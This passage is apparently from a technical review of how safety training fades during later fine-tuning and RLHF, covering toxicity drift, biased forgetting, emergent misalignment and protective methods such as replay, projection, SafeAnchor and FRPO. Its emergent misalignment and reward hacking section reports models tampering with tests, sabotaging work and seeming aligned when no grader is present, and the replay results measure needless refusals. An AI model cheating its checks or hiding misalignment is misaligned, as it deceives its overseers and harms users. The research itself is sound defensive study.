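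Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, tested ways to filter out hostile users. They trained a classifier to separate safe from unsafe messages, using 200 labelled examples, half of them from simulated trolls. There were two kinds of troll. The first gave the wrong label 80 percent of the time. The second sent only unsafe messages, written to be hard to detect, and marked them as safe. To find suspect labels, the researchers trained models on part of the data and compared the models' predictions with the users' labels on the rest. The table gives the classifier's error rate.

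| Training method | No trolls | Trolls who reverse labels | Trolls who mark unsafe messages as safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 4% | 31% | 21% |
| Remove suspect messages | 5% | 19% | 31% |
| Remove suspect users and messages | 5% | 12% | 28% |
| Remove every troll message (ideal case) | 4% | 8% | 5% |

Judging users by their whole record worked best against trolls who reversed labels, because they tended to do it repeatedly. Against trolls who marked unsafe messages as safe, filtering made the classifier worse. Only 29 percent of the messages the simpler filter singled out came from trolls, probably because the models doing the checking had been trained on the same corrupted labels.

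Ju and colleagues measured a classifier's errors, not a chatbot's language. But a reward model also learns from people's judgements, so the same corruption could affect the reward in RLHF.

### A return towards pretraining text

Pretraining text contains a lot of abuse, and post-training makes a model less likely to reproduce it. If later training pulls the model back towards its pretrained behaviour, as the elasticity theory predicts, its output should become more toxic again.

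Hawkins and colleagues tested whether the drift leads to toxic output by fine-tuning six small chat models, each on Dolly, the collection of ordinary instructions, which contains no deliberately toxic text. They then used a hate speech classifier to score the models' responses to 2,400 prompts, including 1,000 chosen because they were severely toxic.

| Model | Pretrained | Developer's chat version | After training on Dolly |
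|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 9.2% | 6.3% | 5.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7.8% | 4.1% | 7.3% |
| Gemma-2B | 5.0% | 1.1% | 8.8% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 6.6% | 0.6% | 6.0% |
| Phi-3-mini | – | 3.5% | 6.6% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | – | 3.9% | 6.4% |

Toxicity rose in five of the six models, and in Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B it returned almost to the pretrained level. This is the most direct evidence that harmless training data can make a model's language more toxic. But a return to pretrained behavior cannot fully explain the increase, because Gemma-2B became considerably more toxic than its pretrained version.

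The prompts may account for part of the rise. Most are the openings of sentences from the web, and many are already abusive. A chat model may comment on such a fragment or decline to continue it. A model that has become more likely to continue the text will often produce more abuse, so it would score as more toxic even if it had not become ruder in conversation. On 1,000 prompts chosen at random from the same source, no model exceeded 3.7 percent after the Dolly training.

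The experiment also used supervised fine-tuning on human-written answers. RLHF with on-policy data would probably disturb the model less, for the same reasons that it generally causes less forgetting.

### Uneven forgetting across social groups

An average toxicity score can hide a large change in how a model treats one group. In *Chained Tuning Leads to Biased Forgetting*, Ung, Sun and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned the pretrained Llama-2-7B on one of three safety tasks and then on an ordinary question-answering task. The safety tasks were judging whether a statement about a social group is toxic (ToxiGen), answering questions without relying on stereotypes (BBQ), and replying gracefully after someone objects to an offensive remark (SaFeRDialogues). The table gives the fall in accuracy on each safety task, in percentage points.

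| Later task | Judging toxicity | Avoiding stereotypes | Replying gracefully |
|---|---|---|---|
| School science questions | 6.9 | 43.5 | 3.2 |
| Common-sense questions, five choices | 4.0 | 46.9 | 0.8 |
| Common-sense questions, yes or no | 38.1 | 13.5 | 4.4 |

After training on the science questions, accuracy at judging statements about Muslims fell by about 14 points, twice the average drop. Among the 13 groups, accuracy fell most for statements about Muslims after all three later tasks, and the drops for statements about Jewish people and Native Americans were repeatedly among the five largest.

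Ung and colleagues looked for a cause in the shape of the training loss. If θ is the set of parameters after the safety task and Δθ is the change made by later training, the loss on the safety task rises by approximately

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta\theta^{\top}H\,\Delta\theta$$

where H, the Hessian, measures how sharply the loss curves upward around θ. When the curve is steep, even a small change in the parameters does a lot of damage. The curvature was much greater after training on toxicity judgements and stereotypes than after training on any of the question-answering tasks, and it was low for graceful replies. Across the six tasks, curvature explained 85 percent of the variation in average forgetting. This may explain why some tasks are more fragile, but Ung and colleagues did not test whether it also explains the differences between groups.

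The results provide less evidence about toxic output than the task names suggest. Two of the tasks test whether a model can recognise toxicity or bias, and a model can lose that skill without becoming abusive. The one task that scored the toxicity of the model's own writing showed the least forgetting.

The format of the answers may have mattered too. After training on the yes-or-no questions, the model's accuracy at judging toxicity fell to 53 percent, close to chance, so it may have confused two tasks that both have two possible answers. Retraining on 5 percent of the original safety data restored nearly all the lost accuracy.

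Hawkins and colleagues found that after Phi-3-mini was trained on Dolly, the share of its responses that were toxic rose from 5 to 15 percent on prompts about gender and from 1 to 9 percent on prompts about race, but only from 2 to 4 percent on prompts about age. Each figure comes from only 100 prompts, so the differences between groups could partly be chance.

### Narrow bad training that spreads

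Training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour can make a model behave badly in general, an effect called emergent misalignment. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025 when they fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) produced the same effect by training models on bad advice in eight areas, including health, law and car maintenance (*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*). When a user asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank. Answers counted as misaligned if they showed an intent to harm or control people, or promoted something illegal or unethical. This definition covers a politely worded suggestion to rob a bank but might not cover an insult.

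Evidence for a link to toxic language comes from the model's internal activations. Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, which separates a model's activations into distinct features, and found one feature that became more active in every misaligned model. In pretraining text, this feature was most active on toxic speech by morally dubious characters. When the researchers strengthened it in the original GPT-4o, the model answered like a comically evil villain. When they suppressed it in the misaligned models, much of the misbehaviour disappeared.

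Their explanation is that a model learns to imitate many characters during pretraining. A nasty character is more likely to give bad advice, so training on bad advice strengthens that character along with its other habits, which could include abusive language. This explanation is not settled. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) found that models behaved differently when prompted to play an evil character, which is evidence against a general switch to an evil persona.

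*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) argues instead that narrow training on insecure code erodes a model's existing alignment, which would make the effect a kind of forgetting. But Wang and colleagues found just as much misalignment when they fine-tuned a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests. That version had no refusal training to lose, though erosion of its other post-training may have contributed to the misalignment.

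#### Reinforcement learning and reward hacking

Wang and colleagues also trained the reasoning model o3-mini with reinforcement learning, using a grader that rewarded wrong answers. Misalignment emerged again, and it was stronger in a version trained without safety data than in the ordinary version. Supervised fine-tuning of GPT-4o had shown no such difference. The researchers suggest that a model's starting behaviour matters more in on-policy training, as one would expect if reinforcement learning can only amplify responses that the model already gives.

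Few developers would reward bad advice on purpose, so reward hacking is a more realistic source of narrow bad behaviour. In reward hacking, a model earns reward by cheating, for example by tampering with the tests for its code. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid and colleagues, 2025), Anthropic researchers told a model about possible cheats, in its prompts or through invented documents, and then used reinforcement learning on programming tasks from Anthropic's production training. The model learned to cheat, and it also sabotaged work and cooperated with malicious users in unrelated tests.

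Other groups have found weaker effects. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) repeated the experiment with open models at the UK AI Security Institute. Most of the models learned to cheat, but broader misbehaviour was inconsistent. In one of the worst runs, the model misbehaved 12.8 percent of the time on average across six tests, mostly because of a single test where the rate was 65 percent. On the questions Betley and colleagues used, the rate was 2.5 percent.

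In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, Yudelson and Ivanov did not tell their two models about the cheats beforehand. Both models learned a wide range of cheats but showed essentially no other misbehaviour. Both did become broadly misaligned after supervised fine-tuning, so they were not immune to misalignment.

An experiment at Anthropic suggests that such a model may be learning to seek reward. In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) trained a large Claude model on 80 production environments that they knew it could cheat. The model became willing to take seriously harmful actions to satisfy a grader, but it appeared aligned when there was no clear grader or nothing to gain from misbehaving. A model like this might well insult people if it expected a reward for doing so, but it would have little reason to insult them in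 an ordinary chat.

None of these reinforcement learning experiments measured insults or hate speech separately, so they are at best indirect evidence of a toxic shift. Standard tests could also miss such a shift. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) trained DeepSeek-V3.1 on insecure code mixed with harmless conversations. The model appeared aligned on the usual questions whatever the mixture. But when a system prompt mentioned coding, misaligned answers became more common as the share of insecure code rose. Abuse learned from one group of users might also appear only in conversations that resemble theirs.

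### Bad habits fade too

Later training can also weaken toxic behaviour. In *Learning and Forgetting Unsafe Examples in Large Language Models*, Zhao, Deng and colleagues (2023) first fine-tuned LLaMA-7B on safe text, which gave it an average toxicity score of 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1. They then trained it on a mixture in which half the examples were toxic, and the score rose to 0.45. Further training on safe text lowered it to 0.05.

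During that last stage, the model forgot the toxic examples faster than the harmless ones it had learned alongside them. Zhao and colleagues measured forgetting by how much less closely the model's output matched each example's original wording. The difference appeared only in the larger models they tested, and only when the safe text addressed toxicity too. When the safe text addressed another kind of harm, the model forgot toxic and harmless examples at about the same rate. A round of RLHF on recipes and emails therefore probably wouldn't make a model forget toxic habits faster than harmless ones.

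The forgetting was not permanent either. When Zhao and colleagues alternated between training on data with biased answers and training on unbiased data, the bias returned as soon as the biased data did, and it grew stronger over the repeated sessions. Screening the data beforehand worked better. They trained a copy of the model on the mixed data and then on safe text, discarded the examples that the copy forgot fastest, and trained the original model on the rest. This kept the toxicity score at 0.11, compared with 0.43 when they left the toxic examples in and added an equal number of safe ones.

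Emergent misalignment is easier to reverse with unrelated data. Wang and colleagues trained their insecure-code model on correct health advice, and after 35 small updates only 0.5 percent of its answers were misaligned. Training on secure code reduced the figure to 0.1 percent. Unrelated data may have done so much more here than in Zhao and colleagues' study because Wang and colleagues tracked a general tendency rather than the wording of particular examples. If a nasty persona began to emerge during one round of RLHF, ordinary good answers in the next might suppress it.

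Even feedback that rewards harmful behavior does not necessarily produce toxic language, because a chatbot can win approval by validating people without insulting them. In the experiment by Williams and colleagues, toxicity scores did not always rise.

### When a toxic shift is likely

Drift toward toxic output is most likely in products where abuse is part of the appeal, such as a companion app with cruel characters or a chatbot that mocks its users for fun. The model already produces some abusive replies, users reward them, and similar prompts return in every batch, so the drift would come from the reward rather than from forgetting. If the developer also replaces the reference model after each round, the share of abusive replies can compound as calculated earlier for unsafe answers.

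Without such a reward, a shift toward toxic output is more likely if the update includes supervised fine-tuning. Hawkins and colleagues found that fine-tuning on harmless examples raised toxicity in five of the six small models they tested. Unscreened conversations with real users would also include some abuse for the model to imitate. The rise would probably appear first on hostile or loaded prompts, which ordinary batches rarely contain, and it could be larger for some social groups than for others.

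A general assistant that learns on-policy from ordinary users is much less likely to gradually become abusive than to stop refusing requests or flatter users more. Users see its tone in every reply, and most dislike being insulted. But many like being agreed with, and few ever see how it answers a dangerous request.

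## Methods for keeping safety training in place

Most methods for protecting safety training focus on refusals, which can fade without anyone noticing. Some act during the later training, either by reusing old safety examples or by restricting what each update can change. Others prepare the model before the later training starts. Nearly all the published tests used SFT, so it is uncertain how much these methods would help in continued RLHF.

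### Replaying safety examples

Replay mixes examples from earlier training into later training. It has been part of RLHF for language models since InstructGPT, for which OpenAI mixed pretraining text into the reinforcement learning stage. Sun, Zhang and colleagues note in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) that this kind of replay can reduce the loss of general abilities but takes more computing power. To keep a model refusing harmful requests, a developer has to replay safety examples instead of pretraining text.

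Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025), in *Unforgotten Safety*, compared replay with other methods in a setting where customers upload their own data to customise a model. They first trained the base version of Llama-2-7B on 10,000 safety examples. Half were harmful requests with refusals, and half were harmless requests that looked harmful. They then fine-tuned the model on school maths problems (GSM8K), film reviews or Python code, using one of several protective methods:

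- Dark experience replay (DER) stores safety prompts along with the logits that the safety-trained model produced for them, which are its raw scores for each possible next token. Later training penalises the model for departing from those scores.
- A-GEM uses stored safety examples to check each update. If an update would make the model worse on them, A-GEM removes the conflicting part.
- Learning without forgetting (LwF) needs no stored examples. It keeps the model's internal activations on the new data close to those of the safety-trained version.
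- Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) penalises changes to the parameters that matter most for the safety examples.
- MagMax lets training run normally, then merges the safety-trained and final models. For each parameter, it takes the value that lies further from the base model.

The table gives the results for school maths, with attack success averaged over three test sets. In some runs, Alssum and colleagues replaced part of the customer's data with harmful requests and answers.

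| Method | Attack success, harmless data | Attack success, 10% harmful | Attack success, 30% harmful | Maths score, harmless data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 66.0% | 76.7% | 84.8% | 24.8% |
| DER | 0.5% | 2.3% | 4.8% | 22.0% |
| A-GEM | 0.9% | 16.6% | – | 22.6% |
| LwF | 2.7% | 2.7% | 59.9% | 20.4% |
| MagMax | 16.0% | – | – | 22.8% |
| EWC | 44.8% | – | – | 23.8% |

When the new data were harmless, the methods that stored safety examples worked best. The runs with harmful data are closer to a round of RLHF in which some of the feedback favours compliance. A-GEM was less effective in those runs, probably because the new data and the stored refusals trained the model towards opposite responses. LwF failed once harmful examples made up 20 percent of the data. Its published results for 10 percent may be a reporting error, because the attack success rates on all three tasks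 are identical to those for harmless data.

DER needed few stored examples. With 10 percent harmful data, 250 examples held attack success at 2.3 percent, and 50 held it at 3.5 percent. The main drawback was needless refusals. The model trained with DER refused 14.4 percent of harmless requests that sounded dangerous, compared with 1.3 percent after ordinary fine-tuning and 3.0 percent with LwF. The stored examples were all refusals of harmful requests, so they trained the model when to refuse but not when to answer.

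#### Written refusals or the old model's predictions

Replay can train the model on written refusals or on its own earlier predictions. *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, published in October 2026, tested the two separately. It fine-tuned Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B chat models on three tasks in sequence: completing code, summarising German news and answering science questions. Each task had 5,000 examples. The replay runs added the same 500 safety examples to every task. Of these, 350 were harmful requests with refusals and 150 were harmless requests with helpful answers.

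Without replay, both models became less safe in all six possible orders of the tasks. Attack success on HarmBench, the collection of harmful requests, rose from 52.1 to an average of 68.7 percent for Mistral and from 5.8 to 33.5 percent for Llama. Llama's final rate ranged from 19.6 to 52.1 percent depending on the order, and was highest when the science questions came last. When they came first, the rate right after training on them was only 10.4 percent. A developer therefore can't judge a dataset's effect on safety from a single test on a fresh model.

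The next table compares the two kinds of replay over three of the six orders. Two of its tests, the difficult part of OR-Bench and the easier XSTest, measure needless refusals.

| Model and replay | Attack success | Needless refusals, OR-Bench | Needless refusals, XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, before training | 52.1% | 13.0% | 4.8% |
| Mistral, no replay | 69.6% | 3.9% | 2.8% |
| Mistral, written answers | 1.0% | 66.4% | 28.0% |
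| Mistral, old predictions | 46.7% | 18.1% | 7.9% |
| Mistral, both | 7.1% | 60.5% | 17.3% |
| Llama, before training | 5.8% | 72.4% | 4.8% |
| Llama, no replay | 38.3% | 11.1% | 3.5% |
| Llama, written answers | 1.2% | 77.2% | 24.9% |
| Llama, old predictions | 4.9% | 74.9% | 4.5% |
| Llama, both | 1.4% | 72.3% | 10.5% |

Training on the old predictions kept each model close to its starting point, whether or not that was safe. Mistral answered about half of the harmful requests both before and after. This helps explain why DER looked so strong in the comparison by Alssum and colleagues, where the old predictions came from a model that had just been through safety training. For a developer whose current model already passes its safety tests, matching that model's predictions comes closest to preserving its behavior unchanged.

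Training on written answers made both models much safer than they had been at first, but also much more likely to refuse harmless requests. Scores on the three new tasks were similar with every kind of replay, so a developer who measured only those tasks would have missed the increase in refusals. Raising the share of harmless examples in the replay data from 30 to 50 percent cut Mistral's needless refusals on OR-Bench by 11 to 15 points in two task orders, while attack success rose by 1 to 6 points.

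The study also removed the internal direction associated with refusal. In Llama, this eliminated 71 percent of refusals after training on old predictions, but only 6 percent after training on written answers. The written answers seem to have taught Llama to refuse in a way that depended much less on that direction. A high refusal rate after replay therefore doesn't show that the original safety training survived. This may not matter for most practical purposes, but the new refusals could have different weaknesses, so a developer should repeat jailbreak tests instead of relying on old results.

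### Restricting each update

Replay works on the training data. Other methods leave the data alone and limit how the parameters can change. EWC adds this penalty to the training loss:

$$\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i-\theta_i^{\text{safe}})^2$$

θ_i is a parameter, θ_i^safe is its value after safety training, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. F_i measures how sensitive the model's answers on the safety examples are to that parameter. A change to an important parameter is expensive, and a change to an unimportant one is nearly free.

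EWC has done poorly at preserving refusals. In the tests by Alssum and colleagues, it left attack success at 44.8 percent after maths training, and it cut the score on the coding task from 20.7 to 8.5 percent. In the four-task series by Bach and colleagues, it halved attack success on AdvBench for one Qwen model but barely helped Llama 3.1 8B. One likely reason is that EWC penalises changes to each parameter separately, while refusals may depend on many parameters changing together.

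#### Gradient projection

Gradient projection deals with combinations of parameters. It finds the directions in which a change would affect the behaviour to be protected, then removes those directions from every update. If the columns of U are perpendicular directions of length one and g is the gradient of the new training loss, the model trains on

$$\tilde g=g-UU^{\top}g$$

For example, suppose a model has two parameters and the protected behaviour depends only on the first. A gradient of (3, 4) then becomes (0, 4), so the model still learns from the new example, but only through the second parameter.

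Sun and colleagues used projection on the reverse problem, protecting the general abilities of Qwen and Llama models during safety training. SFT and then DPO on safety data lowered Qwen2.5-7B's score for following precise instructions from 64.3 to 51.9 percent. With projection, the score after training was 64.0 percent, and the model resisted harmful requests slightly better than without it.

The protected directions shift as the model changes, so Sun and colleagues recalculated them every five steps in the DPO runs. When they calculated the directions only once, accuracy on short factual questions fell from 3.3 to 1.5 percent, no better than without projection. The extra calculations lengthened an SFT run from 1 hour 49 minutes to 2 hours 56 minutes. Replaying 10,000 general examples took 4 hours 5 minutes.

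The mathematics of projection works equally well for protecting refusals while the model learns something else. But projection guarantees only that a very small step leaves refusals unchanged. Over thousands of steps, the effects that the calculation ignores can add up.

#### SafeAnchor

Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *SafeAnchor*, swapped the roles and added a check for the damage that projection misses. For each new subject, their method works as follows:

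1. Use 500 safety examples to find the directions in parameter space that matter most for safe behaviour.
2. Train on the new subject with those directions mostly removed from each update. The method relaxes this in layers that matter less for safety.
3. During this training, also penalise the KL divergence between the new model and the previous one on the safety examples.
4. Test the result on 200 harmful requests. If the refusal rate is below 95 percent of the original model's rate, run 200 steps of replay and test again.
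5. Find the important directions in the new model and combine them with the old ones.

Guo and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on five subjects in turn. Their safety score averages the refusal rate with measures of truthfulness and social bias.

| Method | Start | Medicine | Law | Code | Finance | Science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 91.4 | 78.3 | 61.5 | 43.6 | 32.7 | 24.9 |
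| 10% safety data mixed in | 91.4 | 82.5 | 73.8 | 64.8 | 57.2 | 50.9 |
| SafeAnchor | 91.4 | 89.8 | 87.1 | 85.2 | 83.4 | 81.6 |

This is some of the clearest evidence that losses accumulate over successive stages of training, at least with SFT. SafeAnchor slowed the decline to about two points per subject. If that rate continued, the score would be near 72 after ten subjects.

Most of the benefit came from projection. After three subjects, the safety score was 43.6 with ordinary fine-tuning and 82.4 with projection alone. The KL penalty on safety examples added 1.3 points, and the test with corrective replay added another 1.5. The replay ran only three times in 15 training stages. Projection made each training step about 18 percent longer.

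Mixing in safety data was much less effective here than in the October 2026 study, even though both used a similar share of it. Guo and colleagues used a different set of safety examples and included truthfulness and bias in their score, so the two results don't necessarily conflict. But they suggest that a developer can't assume 10 percent replay is enough.

#### Leaving out the most damaging examples

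Bach and colleagues developed a method that needs no safety data. They had found that the training examples with the largest gradients damaged refusals the most. Within each batch, their method discards examples with an unusually high or low loss and measures the gradients of the rest. It then trains on the 20% of the batch whose gradients are closest to the median.

The method lowered attack success on HarmBench as well as AdvBench. Across the four tasks, Llama 3.1 8B's attack success rate on HarmBench was 5.0 percent, compared with 27.8 percent for ordinary fine-tuning and 31.0 percent for EWC. The method takes 51 percent more computing power. It also discards most of the new data, which is a problem if the discarded examples contain what the developer wanted the model to learn.

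The same experiments included RLHF's existing protection, a KL penalty for moving away from the original chat model, but it made almost no difference. Average attack success on AdvBench was 33.5 percent with the penalty and 36.7 percent without it for Qwen2.5-7B, 43.6 and 44.2 percent for Llama, and 17.8 and 16.6 percent for Qwen3-4B. This would be expected if the penalty covered only the new tasks' prompts, as it normally does. Matching the old model's predictions on stored safety prompts, as in DER, penalizes changes on the prompts where safety is lost.

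### Successive rounds of preference training

The methods so far were mostly tested on tasks with a correct answer. In *LifeAlign*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) studied a setting closer to continued RLHF, in which a model learns one set of human preferences after another. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on six datasets in turn. Two concerned harmlessness, and the others covered helpfulness, following instructions, truthfulness and a preference for human-written answers.

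Their method combines replay with a modified DPO loss. If p is the probability that the model's implicit reward assigns to the preferred answer beating the rejected one, the loss for a pair is

$$-(1-p)^2\ln p$$

Ordinary DPO has only the logarithm. The extra factor is 0.81 when p is 0.1, but 0.0025 when p is 0.95, so training concentrates on pairs that the model gets wrong or has begun to forget. This avoids overtraining on old examples, but the model trains very little on a stored refusal until its preference for that refusal has weakened.

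After training on each dataset, a second step edits the change in the parameters. It drops the smallest components as noise, then halves the part that lies along directions used for earlier datasets and keeps the rest in full.

Li and colleagues had another language model score the answers. For each earlier dataset, they compared the score at the end of training with the score just after training on that dataset. Scores fell by an average of 9.2 points with ordinary sequential training and 6.7 points with replay alone, but rose by 1.3 points with LifeAlign. Most of the improvement came from editing the parameter changes, which reduced the average change in score to almost zero even without the modified loss.

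These scores measure answer quality, not attack success. They also average over all the datasets, so gains in helpfulness could mask a fall in refusals. The other two measures count words shared with a reference answer, which is weak evidence of whether an answer is safe.

The comparison included CPPO, an earlier method designed for continual RLHF. According to Li and colleagues, CPPO's original test split a single dataset of Reddit summaries in two and used PPO, the algorithm behind InstructGPT, on the second half. The test used real reinforcement learning but didn't measure refusals. On the six preference datasets, CPPO's average loss was 10.2 points, slightly more than the loss without any protection.

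### Preparing the model in advance

Each of these methods works only if whoever runs the later training uses it. Sabbaghi and colleagues instead changed the original safety training so that its effects would survive ordinary updates. They call their method fine-tuning robust policy optimization (FRPO).

Standard RLHF maximises the average reward of the current policy. FRPO maximises the reward that would remain after the worst change within a certain distance. If π is the policy in safety training and Q is a possible later version of it, the objective is

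$$\max_{\pi}\Big\{\min_{Q}\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\;y\sim Q(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]\;-\;\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\Big\}$$

where Q can be any policy whose average KL divergence from π is at most ρ. The developer doesn't need to know what the later training will be, only roughly how far it will move the model.

Searching through every possible Q would be impossible, but the worst one has a simple form. It is the current policy tilted towards low-reward responses, with each probability multiplied by exp(−r/λ) and then rescaled. This is the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty with the sign of the reward reversed. The number λ depends on ρ, and a larger allowed distance means a smaller λ. In practice, Sabbaghi and colleagues choose λ directly and maximise

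$$-\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\Big[\ln\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\,e^{-r(x,y)/\lambda}\Big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

The exponential gives low-reward responses extra weight. Suppose one model earns a safety reward of 0.9 on every response, and another earns 1 on nine responses out of ten and 0 on the tenth. Standard RLHF rates them equally, since both average 0.9. With λ at 0.2, the first term of the FRPO objective is 0.90 for the first model and about 0.45 for the second. The second model already gives some unsafe answers, so a modest change in its probabilities could make them common.

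When the rewards vary little compared with λ, the best achievable value of the first term is approximately

$$\mathbb{E}[r]-\sqrt{2\rho\,\mathrm{Var}(r)}$$

which is the average reward minus a multiple of its spread. The approximation also shows how to choose λ, because the optimum is near the standard deviation of the reward divided by √(2ρ). In the safety training, the standard deviation was about 0.07. Later fine-tuning usually moved the models by 0.02 to 0.3 per token in KL divergence, which gives a λ between 0.09 and 0.35. Sabbaghi and colleagues used 0.2, which had also worked best in their trials. As λ grows very large, FRPO becomes ordinary GRPO.

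#### Results after ordinary fine-tuning

Sabbaghi and colleagues trained Mistral and Qwen2.5 7B models on the same safety data with either GRPO or FRPO, and the two methods reached similar safety scores. They then fine-tuned the models on either Alpaca, a set of general instructions, or GSM8K, a set of maths problems. After either kind of fine-tuning, the FRPO models refused more HarmBench requests than the GRPO models and gave less harmful answers on StrongREJECT. The advantage was greatest for Mistral after GSM8K, where FRPO slowed the loss of safety but did not prevent it.

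The FRPO models learned about as much from fine-tuning as the GRPO models. Mistral's GSM8K accuracy after fine-tuning was 56.2 percent with FRPO and 55.5 percent with GRPO, and its scores on general knowledge and coding were almost the same. FRPO also outperformed GRPO across 48 combinations of dataset, learning rate and other settings. GRPO had a slightly higher safety reward while the fine-tuned model was very close to its starting point, because it had maximised the average reward without giving up any of it for consistency.

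The size of the effect is clearer in a test on mathematics. Sabbaghi and colleagues trained models on competition maths until they solved 73 percent of MATH500 problems, then fine-tuned them on code. MATH500 accuracy fell to 42.3 percent for the GRPO model and 64.5 percent for the best FRPO model, while both improved similarly at coding.

Combining FRPO with replay, by mixing new responses to 5 percent of the safety prompts into GSM8K training, preserved more of the safety reward than FRPO alone. Other ways of preparing a model can preserve more safety, but with greater drawbacks. A Llama 3 model that its developers had trained to produce incoherent output when asked for something harmful stayed safer after the maths training than a model trained with FRPO. Another model, trained against repeated simulated attacks, resisted fine-tuning so strongly that it lost much of its helpfulness.

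FRPO has two limits that matter for continued RLHF. First, it can train against unsafe answers only if the model produces some during safety training. Sabbaghi and colleagues sampled eight responses per prompt, so an unsafe answer with a probability of one in a thousand would rarely appear. Second, the allowed distance ρ is an average over the safety-training prompts. A later round's KL penalty limits movement on different prompts, so it can't guarantee that the model stays within ρ on the safety-training prompts.

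### Which methods have faced later RLHF

The table shows what kind of later training each method had to withstand.

| Method | Later training | What the tests measured |
|---|---|---|
| Replay, EWC, LwF and merging (Alssum and colleagues) | SFT | Attack success and needless refusals |
| Replay in six task orders (*Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*) | SFT | Attack success and needless refusals |
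| SafeAnchor (Guo and colleagues) | SFT | Refusals, truthfulness and bias |
| Leaving out large gradients (Bach and colleagues) | SFT | Attack success and truthfulness |
| Projection (Sun and colleagues) | SFT and DPO, on safety data | Retention of general abilities |
| LifeAlign (Li and colleagues) | A form of DPO | Quality of answers |
| FRPO (Sabbaghi and colleagues) | SFT and one round of GRPO with a reward model | Attack success and harmfulness of answers |

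Only FRPO was tested for safety after a later round of reinforcement learning on a learned reward. In that test, the UltraFeedback experiment described earlier, FRPO reduced the loss of safety but made the model somewhat less helpful. With SFT, it had preserved more safety with almost no loss of performance on the new task. No method in the table has been tested for safety after each of several rounds of RLHF.

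Matching stored predictions should carry over from SFT to RLHF better than the simplest form of replay, which adds harmful prompts to each batch and rewards safe answers. GRPO gets almost no training signal from prompts that the model already refuses nearly every time. Matching stored predictions avoids this problem because it can correct a small shift in probabilities before the model produces any unsafe answers. Adding a prediction-matching term to the RLHF objective would be straightforward, and it would extend the KL penalty to the prompts it currently misses.

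Leaving out examples with large gradients is harder to adapt to RLHF, where a large gradient may mean only that one response scored much better than the others, which is what the developer wants the model to learn from. Projection should work with any gradient, but reinforcement learning gradients are noisy, and a round may run for many more steps.

All of these methods counter forgetting, but a reward that favours unsafe answers can still overpower or bypass them. This happened when Williams and colleagues added safety data to training on feedback that the model could game.

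### Testing before each release

No method guarantees retention, so developers also need to measure it. The basic procedure is to run the same safety tests on the model before and after each round, with the same settings and automated judge. The tests should cover needless refusals as well as harmful compliance, because replay can reduce one while increasing the other. They should also include conversations typical of the product, where changes that increase the reward are most likely to appear.

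The developer should decide in advance which results would block a release. Under SafeAnchor's rule, a model must keep at least 95 percent of its original refusal rate. A model that started at 98 percent could fall to 93.1 percent and still pass, although the share of harmful requests it answered would have more than tripled, from 2 to 6.9 percent. A limit on that share would be stricter for such a model.

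SafeAnchor compares every version with the original model, which prevents small losses from adding up. If each version had to keep only 95 percent of the previous version's refusal rate, the rate could fall from 98 to 59 percent over ten versions without any of them failing the test.

The number of test prompts limits how small an increase in failures a threshold can detect. Suppose the true failure rate doubles from 2 to 4 percent. With 200 separate prompts for each version, the expected difference is only about 1.2 times its standard error, so chance could easily hide the increase. With 2,000 prompts, it is about 3.7 times the standard error. Testing both versions on the same prompts makes the comparison more precise, because some prompts are harder than others.

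Quick tests can fit even a fast update schedule. SafeAnchor's check on 200 prompts took about five minutes for a 7-billion-parameter model, and Cursor's shortest update cycle is about an hour and a half. A company that updates this often could run a small test on every version and a large one daily, as long as it could still return to the last version that passed the large test.

Developers should keep some test prompts out of both the replay data and the routine checks. If a team retrains a model until it passes a fixed test, the result will partly reflect luck and training aimed at that test. The held-out prompts, if used rarely, give a more accurate estimate of how the model will behave with users.

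When a version fails, the developer can repair it or roll back to an earlier one. Repair suits small losses caused by forgetting. In SafeAnchor, 200 steps of replay recovered 2.7 points of safety, while doubling the steps added only 0.2 points and made the model worse at its new subject. Rollback is safer when the cause is unclear, but it discards everything useful the model learned in that round. The developer may also need to go back more than one version, since the GPT-4o version that OpenAI restored was reportedly sycophantic too.

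Rolling back to an earlier version of the model doesn't remove the cause of the unsafe behaviour. If the reward favoured that behaviour, training again on the same feedback will probably bring it back, so the developer has to correct the reward first. If the cause was forgetting, the developer can repeat the round of training with safety prompts added and use the restored version as the reference model.
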